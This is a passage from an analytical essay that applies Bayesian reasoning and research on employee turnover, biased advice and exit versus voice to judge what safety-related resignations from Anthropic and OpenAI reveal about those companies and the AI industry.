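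It may also be unclear whether a departure was a safety resignation. Sharma's letter, for example, could be a criticism of Anthropic or mainly a personal farewell. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed updating on uncertain evidence by averaging the beliefs that would be right in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose an observer of Company A thinks there is a 50% chance that a departure was a safety resignation. They would give the hypothesis a 60% probability if it was and 16% if there was no safety resignation that year, so they should settle on 38%.

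People do not judge the strength of evidence very accurately. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 participants signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Participants treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were and reacted too little to strong ones, with the switch at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. On the paper's estimates, the average participant would treat a ratio of 2 almost correctly but a ratio of 6 as about 4.

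The experiment was abstract, but Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and in the market for options on the S&P 500 share index, where people had much more money at stake. If the pattern also holds for resignations, observers will tend to overreact to a vague letter and underreact to a detailed accusation they can check, such as Leike's complaint about computing power.

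### One company's conduct or the whole industry's?

Coxon's complaint about the race applies to every frontier developer, so observers should distinguish between two hypotheses when they weigh his departure. One is that Anthropic behaves badly, and the other is that no company can build frontier AI safely while competing with others.

A departure from the most trusted company may matter more for the industry-wide hypothesis. Suppose the observer in the invented example thinks there is a 10% chance that competition makes safety impossible for any company. If it does, both A and B take unacceptable risks. If it doesn't, either company may still take such risks for its own reasons, independently of the other. The observer's starting beliefs about A and B are still 20% and 50%, and the chances of an exit come from the first two columns of the earlier table.

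| Hypothesis | Before | After an exit from A | After an exit from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A takes unacceptable risks | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| Company B takes unacceptable risks | 50% | 61% | 75% |
| No company can be safe under competition | 10% | 30% | 15% |

The exit from A triples the observer's belief in the industry-wide hypothesis, while the exit from B raises it by only half. The observer already thought B might put profit before safety, which would explain misconduct there even without competition. Misconduct at A is harder to explain that way, so the observer attributes it more to a cause that affects both companies. The exit from A therefore also raises the observer's suspicion of B from 50% to 61%, even though nobody has left B.

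This result depends on the assumptions. If A's staff leave readily, as in the earlier variation, an exit from A raises belief in the industry-wide hypothesis only to 17%, about as far as an exit from B. The effect also shrinks if the observer suspects that A's reputation was mostly marketing, because A's misconduct then has an ordinary explanation too. An observer who started at 2% would triple that belief, but only to 6%.

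What leavers say can matter more than the fact that they left. Coxon said he did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners, and a researcher with his view of the race could have left whether the company was careful or careless. His departure is therefore probably only weak evidence that Anthropic behaves badly, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

Coxon's departure is better evidence about the industry, but weaker than it might seem. It shows that he found the argument about the race convincing, but people can be convinced by a wrong argument. Adler had already made nearly the same argument, so anyone who considered it then should not count it again. The new information was that someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic still believed it.

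Outsiders can also learn about the industry-wide hypothesis from people who stay. The Next Web reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Such an admission from the person in charge of the relevant research is more informative than a resignation by someone who worked on something else.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-sale filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. A month later, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay, which shows that competition leaves some room for restraint, though such a short delay is only weak evidence of how much.

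### How many people could have left?

A list of resignations leaves out everyone who stayed. News coverage has the same gap, since outlets rarely report that a safety team had an ordinary week. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers. A computer showed them mainly the numbers that agreed with their first guess. The participants knew this, but many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. A reminder to think about the missing numbers reduced the error by about half.

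Calculating a rate of resignations requires knowing how many people worked at the company and for how long. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it grew at a steady percentage rate, its staff worked a combined 4,400 years or so in that period. Sharma and Coxon were the only two people in the earlier table who left Anthropic, which makes about one such departure for every 2,200 years of work.

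A comparison with OpenAI would need the same calculation for OpenAI. The raw count of five departures from OpenAI and two from Anthropic can mislead. Four of the five people who complained on leaving OpenAI left in 2024, when Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees, so part of the difference may exist only because Anthropic had few people who could have resigned.

Growth can also make a single exit weaker evidence of bad behavior. Suppose the chances given earlier for Company A applied when it had 940 employees, and it then grows to 5,300 while each employee's chance of resigning in public stays the same. The chance of at least one exit in a year rises from 30% to 87% if the company behaves badly, and from 5% to 25% if it behaves well. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 3.5, so the observer who started with a 20% belief that the company behaves badly ends at 46% instead of 60%.

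If the observer also knows that only one person left, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the observer ends at 24%. A company of that size would average about two such exits a year if it behaved badly, so exactly one exit is only slightly more likely at a bad company than at a good one. These figures assume that employees decide independently whether to leave.

How much a departure means also depends on which employees the observer counts. Two exits are 10% of a safety team of 20, but only about 0.04% of a workforce of 5,300. The smaller group is usually the better comparison for a complaint about safety testing, because most sales and finance staff never see the results. Coxon was not on a safety team, so the relevant group for him is everyone at the company who knew enough about frontier models to reach the same conclusion.

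### When several people leave

If two people resign from Company A, the observer can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the decisions are independent given the company's conduct. Six times six is 36, which raises the observer's belief that the company behaves badly from 20% to 90%. But suppose the first exit makes colleagues feel freer to go, so the chance of a second is 50% if the company behaves badly and 40% if it behaves well. The second exit then has a ratio of only 1.25, and belief reaches 65%.

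There is good evidence that colleagues influence each other in this way. In *Turnover Contagion*, Felps, Mitchell and colleagues studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. Employees were more likely to quit when their co-workers had weak ties to their jobs, even after accounting for the employees' own ties and other influences. The researchers also measured job hunting at the bank, and co-workers' job hunting helped explain the effect there. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, reported abundant evidence that departures lead to more departures.

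Bank branches and golf clubs are very different from AI companies, and most of their staff do not resign on principle. But influence could be stronger at an AI company, where employees follow the same arguments and know many of the people making them. Coxon's announcement set off a flood of messages inside Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), and he had openly asked researchers to reconsider their work. If one of those researchers resigned the following month, outsiders should count it as less than a second independent warning. It would still be some evidence, because that person would also have known the company from the inside and could have decided that Coxon was wrong.

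People may also leave because of the same event without influencing each other. If ten employees resigned because their company cancelled one safety test, outsiders could be much more confident that the company had cancelled it, but they would have learned of only one failure.

Press coverage makes double-counting easy because one resignation can produce dozens of articles, most of them repeating the same few posts. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people treated overlapping reports as separate pieces of evidence, so their beliefs swung too far. An article about Coxon adds evidence only if it contains something new, such as his later remark that Anthropic was the more responsible of the two companies.

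An observer can also make too little of several departures. Piccione and Rubinstein argue in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people do not recognise how strong two weak signs of a rare event can be together. Three independent exits, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, would raise an observer's estimate from 20% to 67%. Someone who dismissed each exit because one person's decision could mean anything would still be at 20%.

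Departures are more likely to be independent if the people worked on different teams, left at different times and complained about different things. The complaints about OpenAI's conduct meet this test fairly well. Kokotajlo and Leike left within about a month of each other in 2024, but Hitzig left nearly two years later over advertising, a reason largely unrelated to theirs. Sharma and Coxon also worked on different teams and left Anthropic seven months apart. Their departures may be just as independent, but together they are still weak evidence of misconduct because neither man described any.

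## Who joins a safety-founded company, and does that strengthen or weaken its leavers' warnings?

Who joins a company partly determines how readily its staff would leave even if nothing were wrong. Anthropic's founding purpose could attract two kinds of people. Some join because they are afraid of AI, and they may leave over a minor problem, so their exits are weaker evidence of a serious one. Others join because they agree that a careful company should compete at the frontier. They have already put up with commercial pressure and with work that makes models more capable. If one of them leaves over safety, it is probably because of something they hadn't been prepared to accept, so the exit is stronger evidence.

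Many people at Anthropic seem both to fear AI and to believe that their own work makes a catastrophe less likely. The Next Web reported that Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed, whereas Coxon left with much the same fear. So fear of AI is a poor guide to who will resign. How firmly people believe that their work helps also matters, and outsiders can rarely see that.

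### Advice against the adviser's leaning

The political scientist Randall Calvert studied how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains his argument that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

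An adviser sees detailed evidence and reduces it to a yes or no. An adviser who already favours a plan will say yes unless the evidence against it is strong, so others learn little about that evidence unless the adviser says no.

As an invented example, suppose three employees of the same company see the same internal evidence, and an outside observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the company behaves badly.

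| | Believes in the company | Neutral | Worried about all frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of condemning the company if it behaves badly | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of condemning it if it behaves well | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a condemnation | 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Observer's belief after a condemnation | 71% | 47% | 27% |
| Observer's belief if the employee does not condemn it | 17% | 9% | 6% |

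A condemnation is most alarming when it comes from someone who believed in the company. A worried employee's decision not to condemn the company is the most reassuring, because they would have condemned it over almost anything. For the same reason, Coxon's remark that he did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners is better evidence than the same remark from a company spokesman.

Outsiders often don't know which kind of employee has spoken. If half the staff are believers and half are worried, a condemnation from an unidentified employee has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8, which raises an observer's probability that the company is behaving badly from 20% to 31%. The ratio is low because most critics come from the worried half, which produces 97% of condemnations if the company behaves well.

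A person's leanings can also differ by subject. Condemnation of Anthropic is unexpected from someone who believes in the company, but a warning from an Anthropic researcher that AI is dangerous is not, since the company says so itself. Coxon's statements about the danger therefore added little. His rejection of the argument for racing was less predictable, because he had spent three years at companies that build frontier models. But he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, so there is little reason to think he was ever a firm believer in it.

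By the same logic, some of the most informative warnings that week may have come from OpenAI, the company with the more commercial reputation. Hours before Coxon's posts, its vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark said he was not sure of the answer, but by his own account the question was new to him.

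Evidence from elections suggests that people do respond to advice in this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that newspaper endorsements made readers more likely to support the recommended candidate, and that endorsements against a newspaper's usual leaning had more influence. According to Nieman Lab (2008), the study estimated that the New York Times had only a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election, so its endorsement of Al Gore had minimal effect. The Denver Post was more likely to choose Bush, and its endorsement of Gore was among the most persuasive.

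Most people who resign from AI companies have no public record of what they thought of their employer, whereas readers can learn a newspaper's leaning from decades of endorsements. An adviser may also slant advice to get a particular result. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser or a less informed one who shares the leader's aims. If the bias is large enough, the leader does better with the less informed adviser. Similarly, someone who wants a ban on more capable models might have a reason to make a company sound worse than it is. Observers who suspect this may prefer an outside auditor who knows less but wants only an accurate answer.

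### How strongly do companies attract their own kind?

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that an organisation takes its character from its staff, who grow more alike over time through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that suit them, employers choose applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave.

If Schneider was right, the people who leave Anthropic are often those who fitted in least. A resignation then shows that the leaver disagreed with their colleagues, but outsiders still have to work out who was right. The leaver might have been more cautious than the rest, or might never have accepted the company's strategy.

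The evidence for this kind of sorting is mixed. Bretz, Ash and Dreher's *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction step by asking participants to choose between job offers from two organisations. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. Other research has found more support for the idea that staff become alike over time. General psychological needs may also be a poor stand-in for beliefs about AI. Two researchers with the same personality could choose different employers because only one of them expects AI to escape human control.

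An employer's good works can affect whom it attracts, at least for short jobs. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, advertised a one-minute task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Some of the 434 workers in the analysis, chosen at random, read about the employer's charitable giving. They would accept 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest. The difference was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers, who normally wanted about 7 cents more than others but gave up most of that premium after reading the message. In a second experiment, with a real start-up hiring freelancers on the website Elance, bids for the same job were 44% lower when workers had learned about the employer's social responsibility.

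Burbano's follow-up questions in the first experiment suggested that workers took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly, which appeals to selfish people too. Some researchers may likewise have chosen Anthropic because a company that talks about responsibility sounds like a decent place to work, rather than out of concern for safety. Their exits would be much like exits from any other company. Anthropic also pays its researchers very well, so taking a job there does not show that someone gave up money to work on safety.

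### When an employer drops its cause

The economists Besley and Ghatak offer a more precise account of employees who do care about the cause in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, a worker chooses an effort level *e*, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, and effort costs the worker *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker receives a bonus *b* and, if they believe in the mission, a personal satisfaction *θ*. The worker does best by choosing

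*e = b + θ*

so belief in the mission replaces part of the bonus. When success is worth *π* to the employer and the worker has no attractive alternative, the employer's best bonus is half of *π − θ*, or nothing if the worker values success more than the employer does.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who also gets satisfaction worth 0.2 from success needs a bonus of only 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. Both sides gain from the match, so the model predicts that workers will sort themselves among employers by mission. Besley and Ghatak note that this can happen in profit-making companies too, citing the cosmetics chain the Body Shop.

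The arrangement can break down if the motivated worker stops getting satisfaction from the mission. The motivated worker gains 0.08 from the job and the money-minded one gains 0.045, after subtracting the cost of effort and leaving out the fixed wage. If the company abandons the mission and the satisfaction disappears, the motivated worker's gain falls to 0.02 while the colleague's stays at 0.045. Another job worth 0.03 would then attract the motivated worker but not the colleague. Departures of motivated staff can therefore be an early sign of what the paper calls "mission drift". But the satisfaction would also disappear if the company stayed the same and the worker stopped believing in the mission. The resignation would look the same to outsiders, so they need to know the leaver's reasons.

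Organisational researchers describe the loss as a broken promise. A psychological contract is what an employee believes they and their employer owe each other. Before 2003, most research on it dealt with pay, job security and personal treatment. In *Violations of principle* (2003), Thompson and Bunderson proposed adding "ideological currency", meaning an employer's commitment to a cause. An employer can break this part of the contract while treating the employee well, because the promise was about other people or the world.

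Their paper presents a theory, and the evidence for its details came later, from other settings. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011) reports a study of Dutch middle managers in education. The managers' sense of obligation to their employer was partly explained by how well it had kept its ideological promises, even after accounting for other kinds of promises. That makes the idea more plausible, although feeling less obliged to a school is very different from resigning in public.

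If two developers drop the same safeguard, the one that recruited people by promising it may lose more staff because they see a broken promise, even though the two companies are now equally dangerous. Such a resignation is good evidence that the company broke its word, but weaker evidence that it has become worse than its competitors.

At Anthropic, the clearest candidate for such a breach came in February 2026, when the company weakened its commitment to pause. Neither of its two best-known safety departures looks like a response to that. Coxon joined afterwards, and Sharma gave no example of a decision he opposed. Some people may have left over the change without saying so. Others may never have regarded the commitment as part of the bargain, or may have thought that breaking it was justified once competitors had made it too great a disadvantage.

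### Who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic?

The split that created Anthropic is the best-documented case of safety-minded staff sorting themselves between AI companies, but people have disputed how much of OpenAI's safety staff left. On a narrow count that excludes the people studying models' internal workings, OpenAI's main alignment group had seven members at the end of 2020. By 2022, four of them were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had led the group, left to do his own research.

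The count changes a lot if it includes managers and neighbouring teams. Dario Amodei led safety teams before becoming vice-president of research. Daniela Amodei, another vice-president, oversaw safety and policy. Chris Olah led the team studying models' internal workings, and Jack Clark was policy director. All four went to Anthropic, as did several engineers and policy researchers who cared about safety without having it in their job titles. Others with similar concerns left for Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, or set up on their own.

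Both counts are accurate. The narrow count is enough to reject the claim that all of OpenAI's alignment researchers left to join Anthropic. The broader count is more useful for judging later resignations, because people can worry about AI without working on a safety team, as Coxon did.

The founders had also shown, through their work on GPT-3, that they were willing to build powerful models. Amodei had argued inside OpenAI for making language models larger as fast as possible while holding back their release. They wanted to get ahead and use the lead for safety work. People who thought nobody should build such models had little reason to follow them. So at first, Anthropic probably selected for people who feared AI but were willing to build it, which supports the view that its early staff would need a strong reason to leave.

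Later recruits may have been more varied. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has recommended that engineers consider Anthropic, and well-known figures in the AI safety community encouraged people to apply. This advice probably reached many people who were already worried about AI. But an adviser who recommends Anthropic as a good place to reduce the danger is also passing on the company's argument, so the people who followed the advice probably found that argument at least fairly convincing.

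Leike and Schulman continued the sorting when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, but it is still far from complete. No published survey seems to compare how worried the two workforces are, and statements by senior people suggest a good deal of overlap. According to Axios, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders said days before Coxon resigned that AI was speeding into a frightening phase that people might not be able to control. Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI also suggests that worried researchers do not all go the same way.

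### What does quiet mean at the company they left?

When the most worried employees leave, fewer people remain who would resign over the next problem, so a lack of resignations becomes weaker evidence that the company is behaving well. Suppose a company has 20 employees who might resign publicly over safety. Each has a 10% chance of doing so in a year if the company behaves badly and a 2% chance if it behaves well, and they decide independently. An observer who initially sees a 50% chance that the company behaves badly should lower that to 15% after a year without resignations. If 16 of the 20 had already left, the observer should lower it only to 42%.

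A resignation from the smaller group, however, would be more alarming. At least one exit in the year would raise the observer's belief from 50% to 73% with 20 such employees, and to 82% with four. The real difference may be larger, because the people who stayed through earlier disputes are probably harder to provoke than those who left. By this reasoning, sorting has made OpenAI's quiet periods less reassuring and its later safety resignations more informative. If Anthropic has collected the people most likely to complain, its quiet periods are more reassuring and its resignations less informative, so the small number of public complaints before 2026 counts somewhat in its favour.

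But companies also hire replacements. After Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI recruited Leike to lead its alignment team and Kokotajlo to work on governance, and both resigned in 2024 over its conduct. OpenAI evidently still had people willing to object after the first wave left. The quiet at OpenAI after 2024 is harder to interpret, because outsiders do not know how many people worried about safety it has hired since.

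People can also be frightened and stay. Coxon told the BBC that his former colleagues were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He had just left in protest and may have spoken mostly to people who agreed with him. Still, Hubinger had said much the same about himself. Nolan thought public support from important staff still at Anthropic distinguished Coxon's resignation from earlier ones. If worried employees can speak openly and keep their jobs, fewer need to resign to be heard, and a count of resignations will understate how many are worried.

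### Has rapid hiring changed who works at Anthropic?

A small company that few people have heard of attracts applicants who care about its purpose. By 2026 Anthropic was a famous company preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people would have wanted to work there for the pay, the research or the name on their CV. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of the later staff had joined in between.

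Nobody outside the company knows how many of the newcomers share its founders' concerns. If 80% of the first 940 employees joined mainly because of safety, but only 30% of later recruits did, the share across the whole company would fall to 39%, while the number of such people would rise from about 750 to about 2,060. Anthropic could therefore have far more people who might resign over safety than it had in 2024, even though they make up a smaller share of its staff.

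Dilution therefore weakens both selection effects for a typical employee, and knowing only that someone worked at Anthropic is weaker evidence of what they believed when they joined. Knowing when they joined makes it easier to judge. Someone who joined in 2021 took a risk on an unproven company and probably believed in its plan, so an accusation from that person would be close to the case where Calvert's argument is strongest. Coxon joined in 2026, when people had many other reasons to work there.

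## Does having nowhere better to go make a departure more or less informative?

An employee who loses faith in a company can leave, complain or put up with it. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed these responses to decline in firms, organisations and states in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving "exit" and any attempt to change things "voice", from a word with a manager to a public protest. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, discourages people from leaving and gives voice more time to work. People with somewhere better to go tend to leave, since leaving usually takes less effort than a long argument. People without a better alternative mostly complain or keep quiet.

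Hirschman started from a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and public money covered the lost revenue, so the managers had little reason to improve. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. A researcher who objects to its handling of safety can move to Anthropic, as Leike did, and then no longer argues for change inside OpenAI. Critics inside Anthropic have no safer-looking frontier company to join.

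Anthropic should therefore see fewer resignations over its conduct and more complaints, and anyone who does resign for that reason should be unusually unhappy. That seems to make a resignation from Anthropic stronger evidence than one from OpenAI, but only if outsiders can tell it from an ordinary change of job.

### A model of who leaves

A simple model shows why. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for either company.

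Give each employee a level of concern about the company. Concern depends partly on how the company behaves and partly on temperament, so it varies between people in a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 if the company is sound and 1 if it is not. An employee leaves when their concern is above a threshold *t*, which is 1 when they have good alternatives and 2 when they have poor ones. The likelihood ratio of an exit, the number that Bayes' rule needs, is then

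*[1 − Φ(t − 1)] / [1 − Φ(t)]*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *x*.

| | Good alternatives (threshold 1) | Poor alternatives (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an employee leaves over safety if the company is not sound | 50% | 16% |
| Chance if the company is sound | 16% | 2.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of an exit | 3.2 | 7.0 |
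| Likelihood ratio of staying | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Likelihood ratio of a departure, with 10% leaving for unrelated reasons | 2.3 | 2.0 |

When employees have poor alternatives, only the very worried leave, and such people are much rarer at a sound company than at an unsound one. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the company is unsound should raise that to 64% after one of these departures, compared with 44% if the person who left had good alternatives.

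Staying is less reassuring when alternatives are poor, because most people would then stay even at an unsound company. The observer's belief that the company is unsound falls only from 20% to 18%, compared with 13% when alternatives are good.

So far the model assumes that people leave only over safety. Suppose each employee also has a 10% chance of leaving for an unrelated reason, such as pay or health, and observers cannot tell the two kinds of departure apart. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3.2 to 2.3 where alternatives are good and from 7.0 to 2.0 where they are poor, so a departure is now more informative where alternatives are good. This is because few people leave a sound company over safety when their alternatives are poor, so 83% of its departures are for unrelated reasons, compared with 41% where alternatives are good. The order reverses once the unrelated rate passes about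 6%.

An exit from Anthropic is therefore more alarming than one from another lab if observers know that the person left because of how the company behaves, but less alarming if they know only that a researcher has gone. If leavers' explanations let observers rule out nine in ten unrelated departures, the ratios recover to 3.0 and 5.1. Sharma's letter was too ambiguous to help readers much with this.

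A more worried workforce can cancel out the effect of poor alternatives. Suppose Anthropic's hires start out one unit more worried, so that their average concern is 1 if the company is sound and 2 if it is not. A resignation threshold of 2 then gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2, the same as for ordinary staff with good alternatives.

Real safety resignations are far rarer than the table implies, so a realistic threshold would be higher. At a threshold of 3, an exit that observers know was about safety has a ratio of about 17, while an unexplained departure has a ratio of 1.2 and provides almost no evidence. The 17 looks too high, though, because it assumes that extreme concern is very rare at a sound company. If one employee in a hundred would leave over safety whatever the company did, perhaps because they object to building frontier AI at all, that ratio drops to 2.9.

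### How often do people leave each company?

The best-known comparison is the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. The report used public LinkedIn profiles from 2023 and 2024 to estimate the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. That share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

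Engineers evidently did leave OpenAI for Anthropic. But SignalFire attributed Anthropic's appeal mostly to things other than safety, such as the excitement around a new start-up, the freedom it gave researchers and Claude's popularity among developers. LinkedIn profiles are also imperfect evidence, because people write their own and may leave out dates.

If people left at a steady rate, the retention figures imply that about 11% of Anthropic's staff and 18% of OpenAI's left each year. If the model uses these as the rates of unrelated departures, with a threshold of 2 for Anthropic and 1 for OpenAI, the ratios are 2.0 and 1.9. An unexplained departure would be about equally weak evidence at either company. The calculation slightly overstates unrelated departures, since some of those people left over safety, and turnover may have changed since 2024.

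SignalFire's *State of Talent Report*, published in June 2026, did not update the retention figures for individual AI companies. It put attrition at 12 large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and about 13% for sales and design staff, but did not state the period. If the rates are annual, ordinary turnover is enough to reverse the order in the model. The firm also found that the mix of jobs at six frontier developers increasingly resembled that of large technology companies. As their sales, finance and legal teams grow, more of the people who leave will have had little to do with training or testing models.

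For newer figures, Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

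These ratios make leaving Anthropic look rarer than it is, because a fast-growing company hires many people for each one it loses, even when plenty are leaving. Zeki estimated that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. That implies about 7 departures a year at Anthropic and 21 at OpenAI for every 100 such staff at the start of the year. If Anthropic had grown only as fast as OpenAI, the same 7 departures would give a ratio of about 14 hires per departure instead of 22. Growth therefore explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it. This estimate is rough, since the growth rates appear to cover several years and the hiring ratios only one.

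People seem to leave Anthropic less often than OpenAI, as one would expect if Anthropic's staff had nowhere safer to go. But they may equally be staying for the pay, the research or the rising value of their shares. Neither company's data separates safety staff from other employees.

### What does the leaver's next job reveal?

A worried researcher can also look outside the frontier companies.

| Destination | What it offers | What the choice suggests |
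|---|---|---|
| A rival frontier company | Similar work with similar access to models and computing power | The rival is better, at least for this person |
| An independent evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research | Testing models for dangerous behaviour, with whatever access developers allow | Outside checks can make frontier AI safer |
| A government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Testing models and advising officials, usually for much lower pay | Companies need public oversight |
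| A non-profit or university | Freedom to publish, but far less computing power | The person can do more good independently |
| A start-up | More control over the work, though investors expect a return | A new company could do better, or could make money |
| Outside AI | A break from the work | No option in AI seems worth taking, or the person is tired |

Former OpenAI staff have taken several of these routes. Paul Christiano founded a research non-profit and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kokotajlo and Brundage also started non-profits. But the options suit some people better than others. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities can do similar work at an evaluator. Only companies with enormous computing budgets do frontier pretraining, so Coxon could not leave those companies without changing the kind of work he did.

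Employers can also make it harder to move. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described reports that DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses that kept some researchers away from rivals for six to twelve months on full pay. OpenAI had reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence. Employees facing such measures need a stronger reason to join a competitor, but a non-compete clause is less of an obstacle to someone who wants to leave the industry.

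Leike's move to Anthropic showed that he preferred it to OpenAI, but he could still have thought both were dangerous. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and when he resigned he said he was leaving the industry altogether, The Next Web reported. Leaving the industry was a judgement on all the companies, so by itself it did little to help outsiders rank them. They know he thought Anthropic was more responsible than OpenAI only because he told reporters.

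A move to a rival can be hard to interpret if the person doesn't explain it. According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before its analysis went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale and the chance to get shares in companies about to go public. An OpenAI researcher who moved to Anthropic over safety without saying so would look the same as one who moved for the shares. OpenAI may therefore have lost more people over safety than is publicly known.

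When someone leaves Anthropic and gives up AI research, one ordinary explanation, a better offer, becomes less likely. They may still have left because they were exhausted or had enough money to stop working. Having enough money will probably become a more common reason now that Anthropic has gone public.

Moving to Anthropic may satisfy a researcher who objects to OpenAI's conduct, but someone who objects to the race, or to building the technology at all, will have the same objection to Anthropic. Adler had no better frontier company to join when he left OpenAI over the race, and Coxon had none when he left Anthropic nearly two years later. For complaints like theirs, the threshold for resigning should be about the same at both companies, so the lack of a better alternative is no reason to give more weight to a resignation from Anthropic. It would add weight only if the person resigning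 objected to a decision Anthropic had made.

### Warnings from people who stayed

If Hirschman was right, people who see no better employer should often speak up instead of leaving. Many did so on 28 July 2026, when employees of several frontier companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI systems which automate AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" this work.

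The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Reported signature counts differ, mainly because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day. Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

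Anthropic's staff signed the open letter at a much higher rate than OpenAI's. Andrew Trask divided the signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The newsletter thezvi reproduced his calculation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. LinkedIn listed 5,567 people at Anthropic that day, more than the company employed two months later, so Anthropic's true share was probably a little above 10%.

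The threefold difference could arise because Anthropic's staff had fewer alternatives, or because more of them were worried in the first place. But Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders also signed, so signing there was hardly a protest. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as well. Signing probably still carried some risk for some people, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories signed anonymously.

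One signature is weak evidence because people will sign a letter over much smaller worries than would make them resign. In the threshold model, an act that people take whenever their concern is above 0 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. The letter was also about the whole industry, so it gave outsiders little reason to think worse of one company than another.

Coxon signed on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories on GitHub, lists Anthropic as his employer. So he had tried speaking up six weeks before he left. Leike, Hubinger and Schulman also signed, and all three still worked at AI companies.

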